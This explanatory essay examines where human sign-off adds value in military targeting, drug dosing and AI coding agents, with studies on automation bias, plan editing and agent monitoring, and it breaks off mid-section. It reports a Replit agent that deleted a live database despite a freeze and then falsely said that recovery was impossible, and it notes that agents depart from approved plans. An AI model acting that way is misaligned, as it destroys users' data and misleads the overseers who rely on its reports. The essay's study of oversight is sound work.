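# Where human approval adds oversight value in a multi-stage decision process: military targeting, clinical decision support and AI agents

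## The four points at which a person can sign off, and what a sign-off is worth

Human approval is a common safeguard in work that relies on machine advice, including in armed forces, hospitals and software companies. A computer proposes a target, a dose of medicine or a software change, and the process stops until a person approves or rejects it. This stop is called an approval gate, and a machine can also take the person's place. Interest in approval gates has grown with the spread of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan a task and carry it out over many steps, such as editing files or running commands, and may pause for permission along the way.

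A person can sign off at four points. At *selection*, someone finds the options and narrows them down to a target list, a suggested diagnosis or an agent's plan. At *authorization*, someone permits a specific action before it happens. During *execution*, a person can watch the action, pause it or abort it. At *review*, someone examines the action or its results after the action is over. The worth of a sign-off depends heavily on when it happens, because at each point the signer sees different evidence, can change different things and has a different amount of time.

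### One ordinary case in each field

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US targeting manual, describes how a planned air strike comes about. During selection, analysts build an electronic folder on each potential target, covering what it does for the enemy, how vulnerable it is and exactly where it is. If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misjudged a target, or that it also has civilian uses, intelligence agencies can vet it. A validation board then checks each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. People at this stage can open the full folder and can still drop the target, restrict how it may be attacked or ask for more intelligence. They may have days or weeks if the target is known well in advance.

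Authorization comes when staff present a prioritized list to the commander, who approves, rejects or modifies it. By then the material has been condensed twice, because targeting staff reduce each folder to a brief and the commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. One signature can cover all the targets for a set period, so approving a selection and authorizing an action are less distinct in practice than in the definitions.

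During execution, aircrew and controllers check that the target's identity and location still match the plan, and they can change or cancel the mission. They may have only minutes to do so, and once the weapon leaves the aircraft they can usually do little to stop the strike. At review, when the strike can no longer be undone, analysts assess the damage to the target, the performance of the weapons and any harm to bystanders, and recommend whether to attack again.

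Software has shortened these intervals. CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that a user of the Pentagon's Maven platform can pick a target that AI has detected, compare the available aircraft by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects, all in one interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley is responsible for the program, and he doesn't say how much of the time saved had been spent on human examination. It may not have been much, since CSIS quotes Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, as saying that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data.

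For example, a hospital doctor orders vancomycin, an antibiotic, for a patient with a serious infection, and the hospital's decision-support software computes a dose from the patient's weight and kidney function. Selection lasts a few minutes, during which the doctor can examine the patient, read the whole chart, choose another drug or question the recorded weight. At authorization, the doctor signs the order on a screen that shows the drug, dose and schedule, perhaps with a warning. The doctor can still change the order, but signing takes seconds. In many hospitals, a pharmacist then does a second check at the authorization stage before releasing the drug, often using only the chart.

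Execution is the infusion, which usually takes an hour or more. The nurse sees the bag, the label and the patient, and can stop the drip if the patient reacts badly, but can't remove the drug already given. Review comes over the following days, when a blood test shows how much of the drug is in the patient's blood and the pharmacist can adjust the next dose. If earlier doses have damaged the kidneys, the test comes too late to prevent that.

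In the software case, a developer asks a coding agent to remove duplicate customer records from a company's live database. At selection, the developer can read the agent's plan, which sets out what counts as a duplicate, which copy to keep and whether to make a backup first. Nothing is running yet, so the developer has time to change any part of the plan. At authorization, the agent displays a deletion command and waits. The developer can refuse or edit the command without time pressure, but the command alone may not show which customers' records it will delete. Execution might last less than a second. Many databases let a programmer group commands into a transaction, whose changes stay provisional until a final commit, which leaves a little more time to undo them. At review, the developer has logs, record counts and possibly customer complaints. The developer can restore the records if there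 is a good backup; otherwise the deletion is an *irreversible action*, meaning one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense.

Sign-off is more complicated for agents because the stages repeat. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, divide an agent's run into specification, action and inspection. They note that the action phase can consist of many tiny steps whose individual stakes are low but whose combined consequences are severe. Approving the clean-up plan is one decision, but approving every command under it could be fifty, each with its own small selection stage. Whoever builds the harness decides which of these decisions the person sees. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, use that term for the software around the model that manages its tools, permissions and approval gates.

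### The older model behind the stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions, which are information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Designers can automate each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. Human approval falls in the middle of the model's ten-level scale. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead, and at level seven, the computer acts and then informs the person.

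| Function in the 2000 model | Air strike | Drug order | Coding agent | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Drone, satellite and signals feeds | Weight, test results and allergies from the record | Reading the tables and the code | Selection |
| Information analysis | Labelling possible targets in images | Estimating kidney function | Matching records that look alike | Selection |
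| Decision selection | Ranking aircraft for a given target | Suggesting a dose | Writing the plan and the command | Selection, up to the point of authorization |
| Action implementation | Flying the mission and releasing the weapon | Running the infusion | Running the command | Execution |
| (none) | Damage assessment | Blood test | Logs and record counts | Review |

Authorization and review have no matching stage in the model. Authorization falls between decision selection and action implementation, and review comes after the action, where the model ends. Sheridan's separate account of supervisory control does cover review, because its supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and finally learns from the result. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from those five steps to study developers who supervise coding agents.

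Applying the model to the three cases shows that "a human approves every strike" can be true with almost any amount of automation upstream. A commander who personally signs off on every strike may be approving the output of three automated functions, and the same goes for the doctor and the developer.

### How approval goes wrong

Parasuraman and colleagues made the effect on human performance the primary test of an automated design and put the machine's own reliability second. One reason to agree with that ordering is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes two errors that it leads to. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's instruction without checking it, or in spite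 of evidence against it. Skitka ran a flight simulation in which students knew that an automated aid could be wrong and that their other instruments never were. The aid gave six wrong instructions. On average the students followed about four of them. (They were undergraduates, not pilots.)

Those instruments are an example of *independent information*, which is evidence available to the approver that did not come from the system or file up for approval. For the doctor, it might be the sight of a patient who clearly does not match the weight recorded in the chart. For the developer, it might be a count run directly on the database rather than the agent's summary of what it did. Zhu and Cai similarly reserve the word "verifiable" for results that someone can check against evidence outside the model's narrative. An approver without independent information can judge only whether a proposal is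 internally consistent. Skitka's students had independent information and still made mistakes, so supplying it does not guarantee a correct decision.

Two measures describe how well a gate separates good proposals from bad. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful or wrong proposals reaching the gate that it stops. A *wrongful rejection* occurs when the gate stops a sound proposal. The catch rate is hard to measure because the gate's log does not show which approved proposals were bad. One way to estimate it is to add *seeded errors*, proposals known to be bad, to the approver's queue and count how many the approver rejects.

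*Rubber-stamping* is approving requests without examining them, so that the approval carries no information about the action. Someone who approves everything catches no harmful requests. Someone who refuses one request in ten at random catches 10 percent of the harmful requests but also rejects 10 percent of the sound ones, so their approval is just as uninformative. An approval is informative only if the approver refuses harmful requests more often than sound ones.

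### The value of a gate

These terms fit together in a rough formula, with every amount in the same unit, such as money or hours of work:

value = (requests × share harmful × catch rate × chance that stopping prevents the harm × loss) − review time − cost of wrongful rejections

Requests are all the proposals that reach the gate in a given period, and the share harmful is the fraction that would do damage. Multiplying these by the catch rate gives the number of harmful proposals the gate stops. Stopping a proposal does not always prevent the harm. The agent may reach the same result with another command, or a pharmacist further along might have caught the bad order anyway, in which case the earlier gate added nothing. The loss is the average damage from one harm. The gate's net value is the total harm it prevents minus the time people spend reviewing every proposal and the delay, rework and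 lost benefit each time they stop a sound one.

Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 requests, 2 of them harmful, and the approver catches half of the harmful ones. If stopping a harmful request always prevents the harm, the 1,000 reviews prevent one harm. At a minute each, they take nearly 17 hours. If the approver also wrongly rejects 1 percent of the sound requests, about ten of them, and each takes half an hour to sort out, that adds 5 hours. Review is therefore worthwhile if the harm would have been a greater loss than about 22 hours of work. That is probably true of a wiped customer database but not of a badly named column. If stopping a harmful request prevents the harm only half the time, the break-even loss doubles to about 43 hours. Approval lowers the probability that a request is harmful only a little, from 2 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

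Moving the gate changes nearly every term. One plan may cover fifty commands, so a gate at selection receives fewer requests and the approver can spend longer on each. During execution the harm may already be visible, which can raise the catch rate, but a stop may come too late to prevent much of it. A review after an irreversible action cannot prevent that harm, so any value it has must come from later cases.

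Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) identify much the same factors in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, without the arithmetic. They say success at catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The first two determine the catch rate, and the third determines the chance that stopping will prevent the harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also consider the burden of review. They keep vetting optional because vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies and leave less capacity for the high-risk ones. Any organization with several gates and few reviewers has the same problem.

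The formula uses one catch rate for all harms, so it overstates the gate's value if approvers catch the small, obvious ones and miss the large, subtle ones. It also treats the catch rate as fixed, although the number of requests may affect how closely approvers read them.

### Approval for other reasons

Human approval can serve to prevent harm or to authorize an action, and the same approval step can do one well and the other badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the "human in the loop" to several origins, including aviation, where the person was there to prevent unintended harm, and the debate over autonomous weapons, where the person was there to authorize consequential actions.

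Authorizing an action settles who must answer for it. American targeting doctrine explicitly separates this from catching errors: when intelligence agencies vet a target, they clarify the risk for the commander, but they don't limit the commander's authority or share in the risk of the strike. A signature can assign responsibility even if the signer never catches an error, because the name is on the form whether or not the signer read it. That can be unfair to the signer, and Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Responsibility also doesn't have to depend on a last-minute signature. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent's rules in advance must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions.

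Approval can also respect a person's right to decide. The patient in the vancomycin case may refuse the drug even if every calculation behind it is correct, and that refusal is not a wrongful rejection, because the decision is the patient's. This kind of approval has to come before the action and from the person whose decision it is, so an expert who catches more errors cannot give it instead. A hospital can therefore have good reason to keep a consent form that never prevents a dosing error, as long as nobody counts the form as a safety check.

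There are four common views on when a person should sign off. The first is that a person should decide immediately before the action. American military leaders take this view when they insist, as Task & Purpose reports, that AI will not replace people as the final decision-makers on strikes. The second is that a person should decide earlier, at the shortlist or the plan, while the alternatives are still open. The third is that automated checks should handle routine cases, with *escalation* to a person when a rule or a machine marks a case as risky or uncertain. The fourth is that the action should go ahead and people should review it afterwards, so that they can reverse what they can and correct what comes next.

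## The case for a human decision just before the action

The first view puts the approval gate at authorization. In March 2026, during the air war against Iran, Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, with coordinates and a ranking, and Cooper did not claim that people had found them. Legal advisers still review each target, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. President Trump took the same position in April, when he told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America (2026) reported.

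American hospitals work under a similar rule. Those that take Medicare patients must give drugs on the orders of a practitioner responsible for the patient, and the practitioner has to sign those orders. One exception is a standing order, which lets a nurse start a treatment in defined circumstances and have the doctor sign afterwards. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 applies the same idea to software. It exempts some decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the program.

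Software developers usually require a human decision only where a mistake would be hard to undo, whereas the commander promises one on every strike. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, asked the user to confirm before it placed an order or sent an email, but not before every click. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, lets a team block a deployment until a designated reviewer approves it. The developers' approach produces far fewer approval requests, which matters for the main objection to requiring a decision just before the action.

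### Why the last gate

One argument for a human decision just before the action is that errors can enter at any earlier stage: an analyst mislabels a building, a staff officer drops a caveat from the summary, or someone mistypes a coordinate. Because a gate at authorization comes after all these stages, it can stop errors that a gate at selection comes too early to catch.

Suppose a batch of proposals contains ten errors, six made during selection and four made afterwards, while staff summarize the choices and enter the details. An approver at selection who catches half of the errors present stops three. An approver at authorization can stop as many by catching only 30 percent, because all ten errors are present by then. In general, the later approver stops more errors if their catch rate is higher than the earlier approver's catch rate multiplied by the share of errors that already exist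 at the earlier stage. The later approver can therefore be considerably worse at spotting errors and still stop more of them. But this advantage depends on the later approver's catch rate, and they may be unable to see errors made before the proposals reach them.

Mitchell and colleagues make a related argument about AI agents. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. Testing before release therefore can't replace judgment while the agent is running. A person approving an action at the authorization stage at least has a specific command to judge.

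Another argument for deciding just before the action is that the latest information is available then. A check only establishes how things stood when someone made it, and any change before the action can make it worthless, a problem programmers call "time of check to time of use". A kidney test may come back after the doctor has chosen a dose. A colleague may add records to a database after the developer has approved a plan to clean it. Target lists can be much older than a dosing decision or a cleanup plan. A US defense official cited in the Inquirer's story said that analysts work from data going back years and may not notice changes on the ground. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to outdated data as a possible cause of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

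This is a good reason to check the situation again just before acting, but a weaker reason to require approval at that point. The commander gains nothing from approving late if the folder is the same one analysts compiled three years ago. Someone has to collect new information, and the approver has to see it.

The case for a late gate is easiest to make when the action is irreversible. If a developer can restore a file in a minute, it may be cheaper to let the agent go ahead and fix the occasional mistake. Nobody can do that with a missile strike or a drug already in the bloodstream. Authorization is the last point at which a refusal prevents all of the harm, and if the approver is unsure, waiting usually costs less than a wrong action would. (Not always: an antibiotic for sepsis can't wait long, and a mobile target may leave.)

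A coding agent's failure in July 2025 shows what can happen without such a gate. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to Lemkin's account on X, the agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin had asked for approval at authorization, but only through an instruction in the conversation, which the agent could fail to follow. No software was in place to block the command until he approved it.

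The agent reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but this was false, and Lemkin recovered the records. The deletion was reversible, although Lemkin had no good way of knowing that at the time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation doesn't require anyone's approval, and it is the better fix for deletions that an agent never has to make. Approval makes more sense for deletions that are sometimes necessary.

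The last argument is about who is accountable for the result. At a Senate hearing on AI-enabled drones, a defense witness named Marks was asked about human oversight and said that any commander who deploys such a system has to comply with the law of armed conflict (Senator Kelly's office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*). Senator Mark Kelly was not satisfied, because that law may not be clear about machines that help choose targets. A final human decision seems to settle who is accountable, because one identifiable person could have said no and nobody else's choice came between that person and the harm.

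Common-law courts once reasoned this way about accidents. Under the "last clear chance" doctrine, a driver who had the final opportunity to avoid a collision could bear the whole loss even if the other party had been careless first. Most American states now divide the blame according to fault, partly because the older rule let careless people off too easily. Similarly, holding the commander solely responsible may excuse the analyst who left a school on a target list and the company that built the ranking software. A final signature makes it easier to find at least one responsible person if someone records and discloses it. Early reports on the Minab strike could not establish who had approved the target.

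### What the rules require

Three rules often come up as support for a human decision right before the action. None of them requires one in every case.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

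The directive's definitions confirm this reading. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Because the directive permits such weapons, it can't also require a person to approve each engagement. For many of them, it requires senior officials to review the weapon before development and again before it enters service. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, so the required human choice occurs when the targets are selected.

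The directive also deals with weapons, while Maven is mostly a tool for planning and choosing targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal that would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI systems that support or influence decisions about the use of force, including target development. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems and found that both affect the role of humans in targeting decisions. Under the current directive, though, Cooper's promise about final decisions rests largely on policy and practice.

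The Pentagon can change that policy without Congress. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Defense Department memo on AI "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. The memo may not have changed the directive itself, since Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, still cited that requirement as the department's rule in a June letter to the armed services committees. Tsotniashvili, an academic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), warns that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise its directives. The Senate defense bill would write Directive 3000.09 into law, which would make it harder to revise but would not by itself define "appropriate" more precisely.

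Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires precautions in attack. The United States has signed but never ratified the protocol, although American military manuals contain similar duties. The article applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers the staff as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

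Those duties apply during selection and authorization. During execution, the attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Article 57 therefore supports the argument from current information, but it does not give a final signature special weight. If planners failed to verify what they feasibly could have, a commander's careful approval does not make up for that failure.

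Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems that screen job applicants. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, and an ordinary coding agent usually isn't high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These abilities cover authorization, execution and part of review, but the article doesn't specify how to combine them.

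Article 14 specifies when humans must approve a decision for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if it would be disproportionate. This is the clearest requirement in any of the three texts for human approval before an action.

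As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply Article 14 from August 2, 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2027 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

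### Approval in name only

The main objection is that the person who makes the final decision may have no real influence on the outcome. On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

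Two of the five witnesses came from organizations that had set out their positions in June. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other conditions, life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated" and users can mentally handle the speed and scale of military systems. Amnesty International published a *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. According to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), more than 200 groups and advocates backed that call and said that a "human in the loop" is not an adequate safeguard. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) similarly warns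 that automation bias and the loss of human skill could reduce oversight to a "procedural formality".

The Inquirer's story puts the American total in Iran at 5,500 targets by March 11, the twelfth day of the war, or about 460 a day. A single approver working around the clock would have had roughly three minutes for each. Approvers probably had more time than that, since several commanders can approve targets and planners had prepared many of them before the war. Still, three people familiar with the vetting process said that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the campaign's speed and scale.

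In an earlier strike, a human decision followed directly from a machine's detection. During the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, bases its account on earlier reporting by NPR and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. A person made the final decision, but we can tell little from that about whether the commander had any way to check who was in the vehicle.

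Shabibi also compares civilian harm from American operations in Somalia before and after the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that the technology reduces it. If people were approving strikes in both periods, the final human decision evidently did not prevent the increase.

The analysis doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase in harm. The number of strikes Maven assisted is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare them with the rest. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose sharply, which could have increased the harm without any AI. Maven's integration lead called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time, so the result may not apply to commands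 with stricter procedures. The analysis is decent evidence against the claim that AI targeting with final human approval had already made war safer for civilians. But it is weak evidence that people approved targets without properly examining them, because a before-and-after comparison of harm doesn't measure how closely anyone examined each target.

### What defenders reply

Some defenders accept most of the objection but answer that it applies to bad approval rather than to late approval as such. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, concedes that supervision can become rubber-stamping but still argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The group's June letter asks that a person approve each target with enough time and information to judge it. On this view, approval given without that time and information shouldn't count as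 approval.

In July 2026, three House members from both parties introduced a bill that would supply part of the information. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would give the approver independent information, which a second look at Maven's own output would not. The bill is vaguer about the approval itself. It would make lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and the "or" seems to let the Pentagon choose the stage at which a human is involved.

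Military officials tend to reply that the software improves the human decision. Stanley testified that Maven's tools "amplify human judgment", and Cooper said they let leaders "cut through the noise". That could well be true if commanders spend some of the saved time examining the targets, but they can't do that if they use all of it to strike faster.

Developers have the easiest reply, which is to ask for approval less often. A person who confirms three deletions a week can read each one carefully. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one prompt after another and stop paying close attention. How much attention falls as requests increase, and how that affects the share of errors people catch, is an empirical question. A commander can't cut back on approvals in the same way, because every strike is irreversible.

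Armed forces could instead add approvers. At the pace of the Iran campaign, examining each target for ten minutes would take about 76 hours of work a day, or ten people on eight-hour shifts, which is a small number for an operation of this size. But approval usually belongs to three-star commanders, who are few and have other work, so most of the ten would have to be more junior. If the commander kept the final signature and relied on the junior approvers' examinations, the person accountable for the strike would no longer be the person who checked it.

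## The case for approving the shortlist or the plan

The second view is that human approval is most useful at the selection stage, while alternatives are still open. By the time a final request reaches a commander, a doctor or a developer, someone else has already decided what to ask for. A doctor looking at a vancomycin order can correct the dose, but the screen doesn't prompt the doctor to consider whether another antibiotic would be easier on the patient's kidneys. Similarly, a developer can refuse a command to delete duplicate records, but the command doesn't show that the agent could have hidden them instead.

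*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports the same complaint from some users of OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator. It frustrated them by choosing among several valid options without consulting them, even though it asked before placing an order. They could still refuse the order, but they had wanted to choose the option themselves.

A reviewer who approves early also has less to examine. Changing a plan may take one sentence, whereas changing course halfway through can mean undoing work. In a 48-person experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. But those checks came during execution, so they support checking early more than they support checking the plan.

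### How a target list narrows

American target development removes options in several steps before a commander sees the result. A validation board drops some candidates. A no-strike list excludes protected sites such as hospitals and schools, and a restricted list limits how or when forces may attack certain other targets. Staff then rank what remains and draw a line where they expect the available aircraft and weapons to run out. The commander can modify the ranked list but normally doesn't see the candidates already removed. The list also doesn't show whether someone forgot to record a building as protected, an error that could leave a school among the targets, as in Minab.

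Targeting has more candidates at selection than strikes at the end, so the argument that early approval leaves less to examine doesn't apply. Early approvers do have more time, however. Ten examiners working eight-hour days for the sixty days before the Iran campaign could have spent about 52 minutes on each of its first 5,500 targets, compared with about ten minutes if they had started when the campaign did. But early findings can go out of date, so early approval works well for facts that change slowly, such as the layout of an airfield, and badly for facts that change quickly, such as who is there.

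### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

Doctors can keep some control over selection by making a diagnosis before they see the software's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's estimates alongside the image. The other group recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the estimates and could revise it. A finding counted as present if at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it. The researchers favored images on which that panel had disagreed.

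The radiologists who gave their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They took no longer, which surprised the researchers, but they were not more accurate. The AI outperformed the radiologists, so the group that relied on it did slightly better, and its lead was small because it also followed the AI's mistakes. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

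If we treat each AI diagnosis as a proposal awaiting a doctor's approval, reading first raised both the share of wrong diagnoses that doctors caught and the number of correct ones they rejected. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose reading first makes a doctor catch an additional 20 percent of the AI's errors and reject an additional 5 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, the doctor catches two more errors but rejects four or five more correct answers. If it is wrong in 40, the doctor catches eight more errors and rejects three more correct answers. So reading first is most useful with weak or untested software, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

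The other evidence is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier experiments with non-experts, of which one found that deciding first marginally improved accuracy, one found no difference and one found less reliance on wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers read X-rays of arms and hands, then showed them a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students were reading images with a real abnormality. Every participant read the X-rays before seeing the feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered. Since accuracy improved, some participants must have changed their answers, which most of the radiologists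 at Mars did not do. The difference may be because more than half of the participants in this experiment were students.

### What happened when people edited an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most direct test of human involvement at each stage of an agent's work. The study's 248 participants, recruited online, used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, for six simulated everyday tasks. Three tasks came with a flawed plan (exchanging currency, paying a credit card debt and booking a television repair) and three with a sound one (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

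About half the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps, and the rest had to accept it. About half of each group could check every action before it ran and approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. For the others, the agent carried out the plan automatically.

The researchers had four hypotheses. The first was that involvement in planning would make people's trust in the plan better calibrated, meaning that they would trust sound plans and distrust flawed ones. The second was that it would improve the results. The third and fourth predicted the same two benefits from involvement in execution. The experiment supported none of them. This table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a correct result:

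| Person's role | Currency (flawed plan) | Alarms (sound plan) | Japan trip (sound plan) | Average of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95 | 6 | 54 |
| Checks the actions | 0 | 89 | 23 | 53 |
| Edits the plan | 10 | 75 | 3 | 47 |
| Edits the plan and checks the actions | 13 | 82 | 22 | 56 |

The currency task is the clearest test of whether people notice a bad plan. Its plan put a purchase and a sale into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Among the people who couldn't edit this plan, 80 to 89 percent trusted it. Most of those who could edit it failed to fix it. Editing also lowered the average quality of each of the three sound plans, including the one for the alarm task, where it significantly reduced the share of correct results.

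The trust figures for the other flawed plans overstate how gullible people were. He et al. counted trust in any plan rated below the top score as misplaced, but the flawed credit card plan still produced the right result in 78 percent of the fully automatic runs.

Under the second view, a person should settle the plan and then leave the agent alone. That arrangement, shown in the third row of the table, had the lowest average, although the differences between averages were not statistically significant. People who worked on the plan also reported more mental demand, more frustration and less confidence in the plan.

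This is fairly strong evidence that letting people edit a plan isn't a safeguard in itself, but weaker evidence about experts. The participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and the flaw in the currency plan broke a formatting rule they had just learned in a tutorial. They also couldn't return to the plan once execution began. A developer who knows the company's database would probably do better.

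### Plans compared with steps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible. In the value formula, planning seems to lower the share of requests that are harmful but do less to raise the catch rate. Whether people intervened also depended on whether they could tell that a risky moment called for their judgment.

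Reviewers who approve each step separately can miss an unacceptable sequence, because every command in it can be acceptable on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about this problem. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer files and to send email, but not to email those files to an outsider. A plan at least shows the reviewer both steps together.

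That only helps if the approver reads the plan, and many developers don't read it closely. For *Waypoint* (2026), Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or rushed the review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. They often expected to inspect the result or knew they could reverse it. Skimming can be sensible, because a second attempt may cost less than a careful reading of the plan. In the experiment that followed the interviews, an agent using an ordinary plan built a feature in about 15 minutes for $3.29. But one practitioner said that reading a skipped section would have saved half an hour during deployment.

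Felder and colleagues then built a tool that sets out a plan's assumptions and decisions separately and lets the developer comment on each one. Sixteen developers used it for one task and the ordinary plan mode of a coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) for another. They spent an average of 18 minutes on review and revision with the new tool, compared with 8 in plan mode. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times rather than 6, and corrected or added required behavior 15 times rather than 7. They were also more willing to let the agent proceed, but did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. A better layout can evidently produce more useful comments. It is less clear that it makes approval better informed, and the developers' greater willingness to proceed isn't evidence that it does.

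### When execution departs from the plan

A person who approves a plan, however carefully, has approved only a description of the work. According to interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), some developers review less of the code because they assume the agent followed the plan.

That assumption is often wrong. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs in which agents based on four language models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. No software enforced the plan.

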